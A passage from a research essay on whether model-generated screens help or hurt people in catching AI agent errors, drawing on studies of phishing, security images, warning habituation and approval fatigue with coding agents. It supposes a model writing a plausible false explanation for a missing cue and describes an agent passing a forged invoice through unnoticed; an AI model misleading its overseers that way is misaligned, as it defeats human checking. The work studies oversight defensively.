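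The participants also adjusted to how often the toolbar was useful. When it had the button they needed 50% of the time, they used it in only 71% of those cases. When it had the button 70% of the time, they used it in 86% of those cases. The argument that generated screens hide errors depends on people treating odd-looking screens in much the same way.

People may also invent reasons for changes they can't explain. After using the random toolbar, 11 of the 23 participants called it random, confusing or otherwise unpredictable. But participants often assumed it had a purpose and was trying to "guess" or "help". A bookkeeper used to a model's unexplained choices could explain away a missing line in the same way.

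### Knowing what else should be there

In these menu and toolbar experiments, the program specified which item people had to find. A bookkeeper gets no prompt to look for a bank warning that is missing from the screen, so for missing information, research on what people know about the rest of an interface is more relevant than research on speed.

Findlater and McGrenere (2008) studied this knowledge, which they call awareness, in a 36-person experiment that compared adaptive menus on small and desktop-sized screens. Menus that accurately predicted what people needed improved performance and satisfaction, especially on the small screen, but left people less aware of the other items. According to Findlater and Gajos, the accurate menus focused people's attention on a few features, while people who used less accurate menus worked more slowly but knew more of what was available. A later study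 found that people who had used highly accurate menus also did worse on new tasks.

An earlier experiment suggests how large such effects can be. In *Evaluating Reduced-Functionality Interfaces According to Feature Findability and Awareness*, Findlater and McGrenere (2007) divided 30 people with little or no experience of PowerPoint into three groups of ten. The first group began with all 260 commands in the test version, and the second with only the 44 most common. The third could use the same 44 but also saw most of the others, each marked with a small cross. Everyone did a short task and then a longer one with the full set of commands.

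Afterwards, the participants saw a list of 20 real commands that neither task had required, mixed with five plausible fake ones such as "Assign Slide Manager". They ticked the ones they definitely remembered. To correct for guessing, the researchers subtracted the share of fake commands each person ticked from the share of real commands they ticked.

After this correction, people who had started with the full set recognised the equivalent of 7.1 of the 20 commands, while those who had started with the reduced set recognised 3.1. Before the correction, the full-set group had ticked 46% of the real commands and 10% of the invented ones, and the reduced-set group had ticked 36% and 24%. People who had seen crosses scored 6.2, but the study was too small to show reliably whether marking the commands was better than hiding them.

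The difference appeared even though the reduced version hid the other commands only during the short task, and everyone had spent about 26 minutes with the full program by the time of the test. Greater awareness did not clearly help people work. All three groups took about the same time to find the 18 unfamiliar commands they needed for the longer task, though the researchers suspect that this measure was too coarse to detect a difference. *Supporting feature awareness and improving performance with personalized graphical user interfaces*, Findlater's 2009 doctoral thesis covering this series of studies, reports that personalisation can affect both recognition of unused features and performance on new tasks that require them.

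A generated screen that shows only what a request seems to need is like a very accurate adaptive menu, except that it can leave out the other items. If the bookkeeper's screens have included the bank's warnings only when a model classified them as relevant, the bookkeeper may never learn that the bank checks every payment. A better model could make this worse, because users would less often need to look beyond what it shows.

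Even good awareness may not be enough to catch an omission. People in the PowerPoint test had a list of names to recognise, but nothing prompts the bookkeeper to notice a missing warning. On the other hand, the test used commands that people had never used, and a line that appears above the approve button every month might be easier to learn.

### Noticing that something has changed

None of these menu experiments planted a fault for people to find. People are also worse at noticing changes than most suppose. They often miss a large change in plain view if a blank screen or a glance away hides the moment it happens, an effect psychologists call change blindness. The bookkeeper never sees the "saved payee" line disappear, because a month passes between invoices, so they have to compare the new screen with a memory of the old ones.

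Repetition does not always strengthen that memory. In *When 120 repetitions still teach nothing*, Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether people got better at detecting changes to a display of six items when it was shown 120 times. People did not improve when the test came half a second after the display, and they reported being unaware of the repetition. When the delay was five seconds, they improved, but only after 40 repetitions, and they became aware of the repetition.

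The researchers propose that people use a temporary visual memory for short gaps, and that each new display replaces its contents, even if the display is identical to the last one. A more lasting memory builds up slowly and helps only after many repetitions and over longer gaps. The bookkeeper would have to rely on this lasting memory. At one invoice a month, 40 repetitions would take more than three years, whereas someone else might approve 40 invoices in an afternoon. The comparison with the research is rough, because a payment screen has words and a purpose, and its user is not taking a memory test. Still, it gives reason to doubt that six monthly invoices would teach someone to notice a missing line.

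People also overlook changes that are meant to help them. Findlater and Gajos mention an earlier experiment in which a program copied useful buttons to a separate toolbar. People ignored the copies between 7% and 19% of the time, perhaps partly because the toolbar was far from the buttons' usual places. In the later toolbar experiment, 10 of the 23 participants said they wanted the copies closer to the originals. A new warning on a payment screen could also go unread if it appears far from the account number.

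Traditional control-room alarm panels reduce the need for memory by giving each alarm its own labelled light in a fixed place. Operators can tell from a light's position which part of the plant has a problem, and can learn to recognise groups of lights that come on together.

Computer screens made this harder by showing only part of the plant at a time. According to Reddy, Woods identified the problem in 1984 in process control displays, where operators had to move between many views and could lose track of where they were, as if looking through a keyhole. Reddy also describes later work by Bennett and Flach, who recommended giving information a dedicated place, providing landmarks and letting successive displays overlap. These principles are meant to keep people oriented, but they don't measure how many faults people catch.

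An alarm panel also differs from the bookkeeper's screen in that a light comes on when something is wrong, whereas the "saved payee" line disappears. Spotting a lit alarm requires much less memory than spotting a missing line. The payment screen would be more like an alarm panel if it replaced "saved payee" with "new account number".

### When the same layout is the wrong one

A consistent layout can still suit the work poorly. Grudin, in *The Case Against User Interface Consistency* (1989), argued that consistency is an unreliable guide to good design and that designers would often do better to study the user's work. One reason is that designers have to choose what a screen should be consistent with, and they may choose badly.

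Donald Norman posted Grudin's summary of the argument to an online discussion group under the title *consistency* (1989). One of its examples is relevant to a bookkeeper's work. A proposed international standard would have placed the plus, minus, multiply and divide keys in that order along the top of numeric keypads, because people learn them in that order. But people generally use zero, Enter and plus most, and the proposal would have put plus as far as possible from the other two, slowing people down and making errors more likely. Keypads usually have plus just above Enter.

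Grudin also warned that developers often make a screen match the way the software is built, even when users see the work differently. A payment program might show suppliers' names and account numbers on different pages because it stores them separately. The layout would be stable, but the bookkeeper would find it harder to see that a name and number did not belong together.

This is a good reason not to use one layout for every task. Approving a monthly invoice and approving a change to a supplier's bank details may need different screens. But Grudin's argument is not a reason to redesign the invoice screen every month. The keys on the better keypad don't follow the order in which people learn arithmetic, but they stay in the same places every day. In a later message to the group, *Re: consistency* (1989), Grudin acknowledged that many forms of consistency help people learn.

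*Consistency vs. Multiplicity in Interface Design* describes experiments in which some people learned one interface and others learned three. Those who learned one did better at first, but their performance levelled off. After extended use, those who learned three overtook them because they could choose the interface that suited each task. This supports offering a small set of layouts for different jobs. It is weaker support for generating a new layout every time, since people couldn't build up the same skill with a screen they would never see again.

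A generated screen might also expose errors by showing less. A wrong account number could be easier to spot among four fields than among 30. In the 2007 PowerPoint experiment, people with the reduced set of commands found the ones they needed faster during the short task than people with the full set. They never exceeded the two-minute limit on a step, while people with the full set exceeded it 1.6 times on average. But participants knew what they were looking for, and the reduced set included every command they needed.

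What the screen does show can also take the place of memory. Reddy expresses this as a simple formula:

overload = max(0, m − v − W)

Here m is the number of things a person needs to consider, v is the number they can see, and W is the number they can hold in mind, about four under load. If a task involves eight things and a chat window shows one, the overload is 8 − 1 − 4 = 3. If a panel shows four, the overload is zero. Reddy chose these numbers for illustration and presents the link between overload and errors as a hypothesis. Reddy values stable positions but also recommends generated interfaces as one remedy for the limits of chat.

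If a generated screen put last month's account number next to this month's, even a bookkeeper on their first day could see that the digits differed. But this depends on the model showing the old number in the month when the new one is wrong, and an agent that has misread an invoice may not recognise that the bookkeeper needs to compare the two.

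## Judging whether people act on missing or altered cues: the evidence from phishing

A bookkeeper who notices that the "saved payee" line has disappeared must still act on it, for example by checking the account number or phoning the supplier. The menu and memory experiments did not test this step, but phishing studies do. In phishing, a criminal imitates a trusted sender or website to trick people into giving away a password or money. A fake bank page looks much like the real one, so the customer has to notice a small difference and stop, usually while trying to do something else.

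Phishing is a good test of the argument for stable screens because bank customers see the same login page many times. Some banks have also added a cue to that page so that customers can spot a fake when the cue is missing.

### Telling forged websites from real ones

Dhamija, Tygar and Hearst (2006), in *Why Phishing Works*, showed 22 university students and staff 20 working websites and asked which were real. They scored the answers for 19 sites, seven real and twelve forged, and used the last site to see how people reacted to a browser warning. The participants knew that some sites were fake and had no other task, so they probably did better than people who are busy with something else.

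On average, the participants judged 11.6 of the 19 sites correctly. The results for individual sites show that they caught 53% of the forgeries and wrongly rejected 25% of the real sites. Nearly ten years later, Alsharnouby, Alaca and Chiasson (*Why phishing still works*, 2015) ran a similar test to see whether better browser signs and greater awareness had helped. Their participants also caught 53% of the forgeries.

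Five of Dhamija's 22 participants judged the sites only by what was on the page, such as logos, layout and wording. They ignored the address bar and the browser's security signs, and got the five lowest scores. A forger can copy how a page looks, yet the argument for stable screens depends on users being able to rely on it.

The most successful forgery was an exact copy of the Bank of the West home page. Its address had two v's in place of the w in "west", and 20 of the 22 participants accepted the page as real. Many mentioned the amount of detail, and two mentioned an animated bear that they thought seemed too much trouble to copy. The page fooled a customer of the bank with expert knowledge of security, who thought part of the address matched the real one. Of the two who rejected the page, one spotted the double v and the other noticed an old date.

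People who had used a site before were not measurably better at judging it. A study of 22 people could easily miss a modest benefit, but this result does not support the idea that regular users can sense when a page is wrong.

The participants also distrusted real pages that looked unusual. 77% of them thought a genuine page from the broker E*Trade was fake. The page had a plain design for mobile users and an address belonging to another company. A bookkeeper might likewise distrust a correct payment because the model generated an odd layout.

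### When a familiar picture is missing

In the 2000s, Bank of America, ING Direct and other companies began asking customers to choose a personal picture. The login page showed the picture at each visit, and the companies told customers not to enter their password if it was missing. The picture is a stable cue, like the "saved payee" line.

Schechter, Dhamija and colleagues (2007), in *The Emperor's New Security Indicators*, tested whether customers followed this instruction. Sixty-seven regular customers of one bank, mostly students, did simple banking tasks on a laptop in a Harvard classroom. Twenty-eight used their own accounts, and the other 39 played a customer with a test account.

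Software on the laptop changed the bank's pages to imitate an attack, with a more obvious clue at each login. It first removed the padlock and the letters "https", which show that the browser has an encrypted connection to the site. At the next login, it also replaced the customer's picture with a notice. At the last login, it displayed a full-page browser warning that advised people not to continue.

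| Clue | Entered password, all participants | Entered password, own account |
|---|---|---|
| No padlock or "https" | 63 of 63 | 27 of 27 |
| Notice in place of the picture | 58 of 60 | 23 of 25 |
| Full-page warning | 30 of 57 | 8 of 22 |

The totals are smaller because the researchers left out people whose response they could not confirm. Nobody mentioned the missing padlock when asked about difficulties with the task, though customers may have ignored it because the bank had taught them to rely on the picture. Both people who stopped when the picture was missing said that was why.

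The notice, which misspelled "maintenance", also explained the missing picture. It said the bank was upgrading the feature and told customers to call if the picture did not return within 24 hours. The experiment therefore doesn't show what people would have done if the picture had disappeared without explanation.

A familiar sign can also reassure people when it shouldn't. One participant reported ignoring the browser's warning after seeing the correct picture. A "saved payee" line could similarly make the bookkeeper less careful about the amount, even though the line gives no information about the amount.

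Across all the clues, people using their own accounts stopped significantly earlier than the role players as a whole. All 35 role players whose responses the researchers could confirm entered the password when the picture was missing, and 22 of them also continued past the final warning. The researchers had told about half the role players that their character cared about security, but this made no measurable difference. The own-account group did not stop significantly earlier than the role players who had not been told this.

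Because of the role-play effect, bookkeepers who test a payment screen with invented payments may be less careful than they are with their employer's money.

Patrick (2007), in *Commentary on Research on New Security Indicators*, argued that the study exaggerated how often people ignore security signs. Participants tend to do what they think researchers want, and because the researchers had asked them to do some banking, refusing to log in meant failing the task. Patrick suggested hiding the study's purpose better, for example by asking people to prepare an investment plan that required a bank login.

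Patrick also suspected that the most cautious people had dropped out. Three refused to sign the consent form over security concerns, and five said they could not remember their login details, which may have been an excuse. A colleague of Dhamija's replied in the comments that people often forget passwords, and that people who worry about privacy don't necessarily look for security signs. Even if all eight had used their own accounts and stopped at the missing picture, 23 of 33 people (70%) would still have entered their password.

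Lee and Bauer (2014) reached a similar figure in a larger study, *Studying the Effectiveness of Security Images in Internet Banking*. They recruited people through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and told them they were testing a new bank's deposit system. Most participants logged in five times over at least five days, each time to report a deposit that was also their pay. The login page displayed an instruction not to enter their password if they did not recognise their picture. At the final login, an "under maintenance" image replaced the picture.

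Of the 482 people who finished, 352 (73%) entered their password anyway. The researchers had divided them into twelve groups to see whether changes to the picture or the study would help. The table shows eight of these groups.

| Version | Entered password without the picture |
|---|---|
| Standard picture | 30 of 40 (75%) |
| Picture nine times larger | 33 of 38 (87%) |
| Blinking picture | 24 of 42 (57%) |
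| User had to click the picture | 29 of 39 (74%) |
| User had to copy a word from the picture | 21 of 33 (64%) |
| User's own picture, which blinked and needed a click | 29 of 39 (74%) |
| Two logins instead of five | 26 of 38 (68%) |
| Message about recent attacks on banks | 30 of 44 (68%) |

Only the blinking picture did significantly better than the standard one. With eleven comparisons, one such result could easily be luck, and the version that combined blinking with other features did no better than the standard picture. Responses did not differ measurably between people who had seen the picture many times and those who had seen it once or twice, but five logins are too few to show the effect of years of use.

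Many people probably noticed the change and continued. Only 7.5% of those with the standard picture agreed afterwards that they had not looked at it before entering their password. In the group whose own picture blinked and needed a click, nobody agreed, yet 29 of 39 had entered their password without the picture. People may exaggerate how attentive they were, but some also emailed the researchers to ask whether they should log in. A few said they would have stopped if the account had been real.

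Making a cue more obvious can't help much if people see it and continue anyway. This is a problem for the argument that stable screens expose errors, because a stable layout mainly helps people notice a change.

The most encouraging result comes from an experiment by Herzberg and Margulies, which Lee and Bauer summarise. Computer science students used a coursework website for up to three semesters, some logging in hundreds of times, and had to click a personal picture before entering their password. About 60% detected fake pages that lacked the picture. But these students had a technical background and could earn bonus marks for spotting attacks. The researchers also excluded the 26% of students who did not try, which would raise the detection rate.

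These rates make the bookkeeper example's assumption that almost anyone would check an odd-looking payment seem far too optimistic. In that example's invented figures, six of the 20 wrong payments looked odd on the stable screen. If people acted on the odd look as often as Schechter's own-account customers acted on the missing picture, 8% of the time, they would catch an average of 0.5 of the six. The average would be 1.6 at Lee and Bauer's 27% and 3.6 at the coursework website's 60%. Payments differ from logins, though, and a bookkeeper may be more careful.

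### Noticing things that don't fit

People do catch many phishing emails. In *How Experts Detect Phishing Scam Emails*, Wash (2020) interviewed 21 IT experts about scams they had spotted in their own inboxes. The experts first read the email as they would any other, trying to work out how it related to their lives, and noticed small things that seemed off. Then a feature of the email, usually a link for taking some action, made them think of phishing. They looked for technical evidence to settle the question, such as a false address, only after they suspected phishing. Finally, they deleted or reported the email.

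In *Knowledge and Capabilities that Non-Expert Users Bring to Phishing Detection*, Wash, Nthala and Rader (2021) asked 297 people without technical expertise about one suspicious email each. Many described similar steps. Respondents had not expected 95% of the emails, and 86% of the emails seemed different from their usual mail. The request for action stood out to 76% of respondents, and 75% felt that something in the body of the email was off, most often a typing mistake or a strange detail.

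About 73% then investigated in some way. The most common check was looking more closely at the sender's address (36%), and 18% asked someone else for an opinion. Some checked outside the email, by visiting the supposed sender's website or phoning.

One respondent described a situation close to the bookkeeper's work. An email claimed to come from a company that paid the respondent's firm for its services, but it implied that the firm paid the company. The respondent knew at once that it was fake, because "we don't pay them", and called the company to report it. Knowing how the two businesses dealt with each other would have been enough to spot the fake without any security sign.

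These findings seem to conflict with the bank experiments, partly because the researchers counted different things. Schechter's team and Lee and Bauer measured how often people failed. Wash and colleagues asked people to recall emails that had already made them suspicious, so their survey leaves out every scam that went unnoticed and can't be used to calculate a detection rate. Of the respondents, 16% said they had fallen for a scam email at some point.

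But the results for individual sites in Dhamija's study provide some evidence that the kind of clue also matters. The researchers described five of the twelve forgeries as asking for a large amount of personal data. On average, participants caught these 73% of the time, compared with 39% for the other seven. A PayPal forgery with a numeric address and no such request fooled 59% of people, while three forgeries with numeric addresses that did ask for a lot of data each fooled 32%. This suggests that people respond more to a strange request than to a missing or altered sign, but the sites differed in other ways too, and the researchers did not set out to make this comparison.

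A likely reason is that people have to read a request to respond to it, but can log in without looking at a picture. A request can also conflict with something they know, such as who owes whom money. Missing items do sometimes raise suspicion. In the survey, 15% said the email lacked something important, while 32% reported typing mistakes and 28% reported something strange.

People may also combine many weak clues into a general impression. *How Non-Experts Try to Detect Phishing Scam Emails* (Nthala and Wash) found that non-experts became suspicious through four different thought processes, each drawing on different knowledge and skills. In an experiment with 87 people, *Forest or trees* (Conway, Yu and colleagues, 2025) recorded which parts of each email participants viewed and for how long, by hiding each part until they clicked on it. No viewing pattern was associated with correctly identifying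 phishing emails, and checking the sender's address did not help. Participants were better at identifying legitimate emails if they spent longer on the sign-off, and worse if they spent longer on the logo and greeting.

Conway and colleagues suggest that people judge an email as a whole, which would fit the idea that a bookkeeper can sense that a screen looks wrong. But they based this suggestion on the lack of a pattern for phishing emails, and their method made participants look at each email in pieces, which might have made it harder to form an overall impression.

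If this account is right, a bookkeeper is most likely to catch errors that conflict with what they know about the business, such as a payment to a company they have never heard of, an amount three times the usual one, or a second invoice in a month when they expected only one. They could notice these on a generated screen as well as on a familiar one, if the screen showed the relevant facts. Few people know their suppliers' account numbers by heart, so to catch a wrong one, the bookkeeper would depend on the "saved payee" line, the kind of sign that bank customers ignored.

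### Explaining an absence away

*Security Indicators Are Largely Ignored*, a blog post written before Schechter and colleagues presented their study, gives inconsistent websites as another explanation for their result. PayPal, for example, had several different login pages, so a customer who saw no picture could assume that the page didn't use one. The same reasoning applies to a generated screen that shows the "saved payee" line only in some months.

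The post gives no data, and the bank experiments provide only a partial test. Lee and Bauer's participants used one invented bank whose login page stayed the same until the final visit, when 73% of them still entered their password despite the change. Variation within that bank's pages can't explain why they did so, but they may have brought the habit from elsewhere. Patrick points out that people often log in to websites that show no security signs and may use other banks that have no pictures.

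Both bank experiments also displayed an excuse for the change, so participants didn't have to invent one. A better test, which none of these studies ran, would accustom one group to a fixed page and another to a changing one, then remove the same sign from both without comment. The closest case is in Schechter's study, where the padlock was missing without explanation and participants still didn't respond, but it was a small sign in a corner that most people probably never looked at.

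The experiments show that people readily accept a plausible reason for a missing cue, even on a page that has never changed before, so a stable payment screen would be vulnerable too. A generated screen could add a further risk, because the model might write the false explanation itself. If the search for a saved payee failed, a designed screen might leave a blank or show an error code. A model could instead fill the gap with a tidy message that the payee's details were being updated, similar to the message on the fake bank pages.

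### From padlocks to warnings

Browser makers have moved away from security indicators whose absence users are supposed to notice. The padlock meant only that the connection was encrypted, and a criminal's website can use encryption too. *An Update on the Lock Icon* (Chromium Blog, 2023) explains why Google's Chrome browser would stop using the padlock. Google had already redesigned the icon in 2016 because many users misunderstood it. According to the post, only 11% of participants in a 2021 study knew exactly what the icon meant, and nearly all phishing sites displayed it. Chrome replaced it with a neutral "tune" icon, 9to5Google reported.

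Chrome's developers instead planned to interrupt people when encryption is missing. Thompson, Acer and colleagues (2025) announced in *HTTPS by default* that from version 154, due in October 2026, Chrome would ask users for permission before their first visit to any public site without an encrypted connection.

This reverses how the sign works. A padlock drew attention to encrypted sites when they were rare, but now that almost every site is encrypted, the unencrypted ones need a mark. Dhamija and colleagues argued in 2006 that browsers should alert users to an untrusted state as well as confirm a trusted one.

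Schechter's results give some support to the idea that people respond more to a warning than to a missing cue. Among people using their own accounts, 14 of 22 stopped by the time they saw the full-page warning, compared with 2 of 25 when the picture was missing. The warning always came last, so earlier clues may have made some people suspicious, and warnings can lose their effect when people see them often. But the difference is large, and for the bookkeeper it favours a message such as "You have never paid this account before" over a "saved payee" line that silently disappears.

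A message like this works only if the program can detect the unusual case. A browser can detect whether a connection is encrypted, and a payment program can check whether an account number is new. Neither can check in the same way whether an agent has misunderstood an instruction, so the bookkeeper would still have to notice some errors without a warning.

### Attackers and honest mistakes

Phishers copy the familiar look of a page, hide the differences and prepare excuses for whatever they can't copy. When an agent misreads a digit, the "saved payee" line disappears, and nobody has tried to disguise or explain its absence. People may therefore catch some agent errors more easily than the phishing experiments suggest, especially on a stable screen.

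In other ways, an agent's error is harder to catch, because most of the clues that made people suspicious of emails would be absent. Most of the suspicious emails in the survey were unexpected, and many contained mistakes or came from odd addresses. The agent's payment screen appears when the bookkeeper expects it, in a program they trust, and names a supplier they know. It may have no typos and ask for nothing unusual.

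Phishing emails may also be losing some of these clues. Language models can write fluent messages in almost any style, so typing mistakes, which alerted 32% of the survey's respondents, will become less useful as a warning sign. The respondents described emails they had received by early 2020, before such tools were widely available. An attacker still has to ask for something, so an unusual request may remain a good reason to check, even in a well-written email.

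An agent can also pass on an attacker's deception without making a mistake. Suppose a criminal emails a forged invoice in the packaging supplier's name, with a new account number. A bookkeeper who opened the email might notice an odd sender address or strange phrasing. If the agent reads the email instead, it may copy the details correctly into a payment screen that shows neither. The new account number would then be the bookkeeper's only clue, unless the screen also showed the original email and the sender's address.

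## Deciding where variation helps: repeated warnings and approval requests

A message such as "You have never paid this account before" protects the bookkeeper only if they read it. Habituation, the loss of attention to things seen repeatedly, is the strongest argument against making every screen look the same.

### Habituation and habit

People habituate to things without deciding to ignore them. Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, in *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), distinguish habituation from habit, a learned sequence of actions that a particular cue triggers. A bookkeeper who no longer takes in the payee line has habituated to it, while one who clicks "Approve" as soon as the screen appears has a habit. The two may need different remedies. Changing the screen's appearance could regain a bookkeeper's attention, but they might still click out of habit. Moving the button could interrupt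 the click without making them read anything.

Vance and colleagues use a theory in which the brain compares what it sees with a stored model of what it has seen before. Its response weakens when the two match and recovers when they don't. This seems to favour stable screens, because a change to a well-learned screen should attract attention, but only if people see the change. Vance and colleagues cite a 2013 experiment in which people saw the same dialog box many times in quick succession before its text changed, and only 14% noticed immediately. People could miss a wrong account number on a familiar payment screen in the same way.

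### Warnings that change their appearance

*How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues, 2015) reports brain scans of people looking at security warnings. Activity in the areas that process vision dropped sharply the second time a warning appeared, then kept falling. The researchers also designed "polymorphic" warnings, which look different each time they appear. People habituated to these much less, both in the scanner and in a second experiment that tracked mouse movements.

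Vance and colleagues then tested whether the benefit would last beyond a single session. In their laboratory study, each of 15 people lay in a scanner at the same time of day on five consecutive days. Twenty warnings always looked the same, and another twenty each had four versions, with an added symbol, a red background, a jiggle or a zoom. Every warning appeared four times a day, mixed with pictures of ordinary software, and people had three seconds to rate how serious it was.

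People's eyes rested on an image an average of 9.1 times on the first day and 7.4 times on the fifth. Brain responses and eye movements both declined more slowly for the changing warnings. Attention partly recovered overnight, but no more for changing warnings than for the others. People couldn't easily fix their eyes on a moving warning, so the researchers compared how quickly looking declined rather than how much people looked overall.

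The field study measured students' behavior over three weeks. Every weekday, they used their own phones to install and rank three apps from an app store the researchers had secretly built. Before each download, the store listed the permissions the app requested. The students had passed a quiz on four permissions they had to refuse, such as deleting their photos or charging purchases to their credit card. The researchers warned them that they could lose course credit if they reviewed too many risky apps.

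The analysis covered the 102 students who completed at least half the days. At the start, students refused 87% of the risky apps whichever kind of warning they saw. By the end, those whose warning always looked the same refused 55%, and those whose warning kept changing refused 76%.

The changing warning had 16 versions, half of them animated with effects such as flips, pulses and swings. Each student saw four versions at a time and got a new set every four days. The list of permissions differed from app to app for everyone, and the rest of the store stayed the same. The versions appeared at random on safe and risky apps alike, so students couldn't judge the danger from the look of a warning and still had to read the list.

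This is the best evidence for generated approval screens, because a model that redraws the screen every month also changes its appearance for reasons unrelated to risk. But the students were looking for four phrases they had already learned, and each risky phrase was visible. They did not have to notice a missing line or remember last month's account number. A changing payment screen might therefore make the bookkeeper more likely to read the account number, but no better at recognising that it is wrong.

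The students also had more reason to keep reading than a bookkeeper would, since about 37% of their warnings listed a risky permission, while only 2% of payments were wrong in the invented example. Vance and colleagues acknowledge that students may have become careless because nothing bad happened when they installed a risky app, although this was true of both groups. The analysis also left out the safe apps, so it doesn't show whether changing warnings made students refuse more of those too. Even among students who saw changing warnings, the rate of heeding them fell by 11 percentage points in three weeks.

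The odds that a student would refuse a risky app were also about twice as high after at least a day without warnings. A bookkeeper who approves forty suppliers' invoices in an afternoon, all on the same screen, gets no such break, unlike one who approves a single payment a month.

### Approval requests from agents

Agents that ask permission for each step can produce far more requests than the app store did. Researchers call it approval fatigue when people see so many requests that they approve them without checking. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) links this to older research on consent dialogs, which people tend to accept automatically when they look like familiar boilerplate. With agents, the request may also lack the information people need to judge the action.

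Anthropic reported in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* that users of its coding agent accepted 93% of permission requests. A later announcement, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), puts the figure at 97%. These rates alone don't show that people have stopped checking, because most requests are probably harmless. A bookkeeper who caught every error would still approve 98% of payments if 2% were wrong.

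Anthropic's announcement also describes a more direct test. A research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers coding tasks and, in each session, replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. Anthropic published these results to support its own product, an automated check that replaces most requests, and the testers were not working on their own projects. The decline is consistent with habituation, but fatigue or hurry could also explain it.

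Users describe similar changes in themselves. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 33.6% said they had become less careful over time, and 20.6% said they approved requests by default. But 63.6% said they looked more closely at unexpected requests, and 76.6% at requests to write or delete files or gain greater privileges. These are self-reports, and respondents may have overstated how careful they are. If accurate, the answers suggest that people concentrate on requests that seem unusual, which is easier when they know what the usual ones look like.

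People who approve more requests automatically may still be supervising. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites measurements by Anthropic suggesting that experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt agents more often. Anthropic's users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. They may read plans more carefully, or plans may need changing more often.

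Showing people fewer requests may not make them review the remaining ones more carefully. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people without software backgrounds to supervise a simulated day of 18 agent actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. People who had to approve every action let about 40% of the excessive ones through. Another group first set each of four types of action to "allow", "ask" or "never". They saw an average of 10.9 requests instead of 18 but let about 60% of the excessive actions through, most of which they had personally approved. However, the two designs differed in more than the number of requests, and one simulated day is too short to test months of habituation.

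A striking design also can't help if users can't tell from the request what will happen. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had let actions through without a prompt. In 31, the prompt was uninformative, typically showing a command but not its effect on the user's files. A request to run a setup script, for example, looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains. A bookkeeper asked to approve "payment batch 12" would have the same problem.

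### A changing signal on a steady background

One way to reconcile the case for stable screens with the evidence on habituation is to keep the background steady and vary only the signal. On this view, variation helps when it marks a rare and important message, and harms when the background varies too. The 2018 field study does not test this directly, because the changes in the warning's appearance did not mark anything. Its result suggests a separate benefit, which is that changing how a frequent warning looks can help people keep reading it.

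A later experiment comes closer. In *The Fog of Warnings* (2019), Vance, Eargle and colleagues asked 600 people online to sort pictures of Batman into cartoons and photographs. After each picture, most saw a routine notice about their score and had to click "continue". At one point, participants instead saw either one of four browser security messages or an unrelated picture of a yellow duck. Half saw this after the first picture, before any routine notices, and the other half saw it after 14 notices.

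Two of the security messages, requests to share the user's location and to install a browser extension, looked much like the routine notice. Judging by the reported odds, about 25% of people accepted the location request when it came first, and about 46% accepted it after 14 notices. Acceptance of the extension request rose from about 25% to 39%, though the evidence for that increase was weaker. Acceptance did not reliably change for the two messages that looked different, which were about saving a program and opening a spreadsheet containing macros. People dismissed the duck no faster after 14 notices than at the start, so general tiredness is an unlikely explanation.

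Habituation to the notices had apparently carried over to the messages that resembled them. But the messages also contained different requests, and almost nobody accepted the one about saving a program, even when it came first. Appearance may therefore not explain the whole difference. *The Fog of Warnings* (2025), a follow-up by the same team (Vance, Eargle and colleagues), adds two field experiments and a brain-imaging study. It reports that making warnings differ from routine notifications, in appearance or in how people respond to them, can reduce the carry-over.

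This supports giving an important message its own look, and it also shows a weakness of component catalogs. If a catalog uses the same kind of card for a bank's warning and a monthly spending summary, a bookkeeper who has dismissed hundreds of summaries may dismiss the warning too.

The other half of the reconciliation, that a varying background does harm, remains an inference, because the routine notice in the Batman experiment and the app store around the changing warnings both stayed the same. If people notice novelty by comparing a screen with a learned model, they should notice less when they have no settled model. But the same theory allows the opposite result, since people might never get used to generated screens and so read all of them more carefully.

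Harm seems more likely over months of use, because even the changing warnings in the field study lost some of their effect within three weeks, and repeated false alarms discourage checking. But no experiment described here compares the two effects.

### A rule for the monthly invoice

The bookkeeper's interface should keep the facts they compare in the same place every month and use one distinctive panel only for a changed account number.

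| Part of the screen | Ordinary month | Month when the account number changes |
|---|---|---|
| Payee, amount, account number and due date | Same places and labels | Same places and labels |
| Result of checking the account | "Same account as last payment", in plain text | A panel used for nothing else, showing the old and new numbers together |
| Way to approve | The usual button | A different step, such as recording who confirmed the change with the supplier |
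| Charts, notes and other generated extras | Free to vary, below the payment details | Free to vary, but never in the panel's style |

The bookkeeper can see the panel, unlike a missing line or security picture. The different approval step is meant to interrupt the habit of clicking. Vance and colleagues cite an earlier experiment that gives this some support. In risky situations, people ignored a security warning less often when its buttons changed position at random. Nobody has tested the panel and the different approval step together on payments.

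The panel also has to stay rare. As an invented example, suppose that in 1,000 payments the agent gets the account number wrong ten times and suppliers change banks another ten times. The panel would appear 20 times, and half of its appearances would reveal an error. If the company also used it to flag 300 large but correct payments, only about 3% of its appearances would reveal a wrong account number, and the bookkeeper would soon learn to click past it. For the same reason, the host application should draw the panel itself and keep the model from using its style elsewhere.

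A panel that appears a few times a year probably doesn't need to change its look. A large company whose staff see it every day could rotate a few versions, keeping the two account numbers in the same positions. Anderson says in *Paying Attention to Notifications* (BYU Marriott School of Business, 2018) that even a few variations can have a substantial effect over time, provided they attract attention without annoying people.

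## Estimating how many agent errors people catch today

The value of a stable layout depends partly on how many agent errors people already catch on screens designed in advance, since the layout can protect only the catches that rely on it. Three studies from 2026 estimate this rate for programming, web research, and a mix of office and everyday tasks. The rates range from under 10% to just over half, and none of the studies involved payments.

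### Faulty code that passes its checks

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to write six short programs with the help of an AI coding agent. Each program did one job, such as totalling a member's charges or building a waiting list for a class. The screen always had the same parts, including a task description, a code editor, an area for trying out the code and a chat with the agent. Before moving on, participants had to pass automatic checks whose contents they couldn't see, though the instructions said the checks covered only basic functions.

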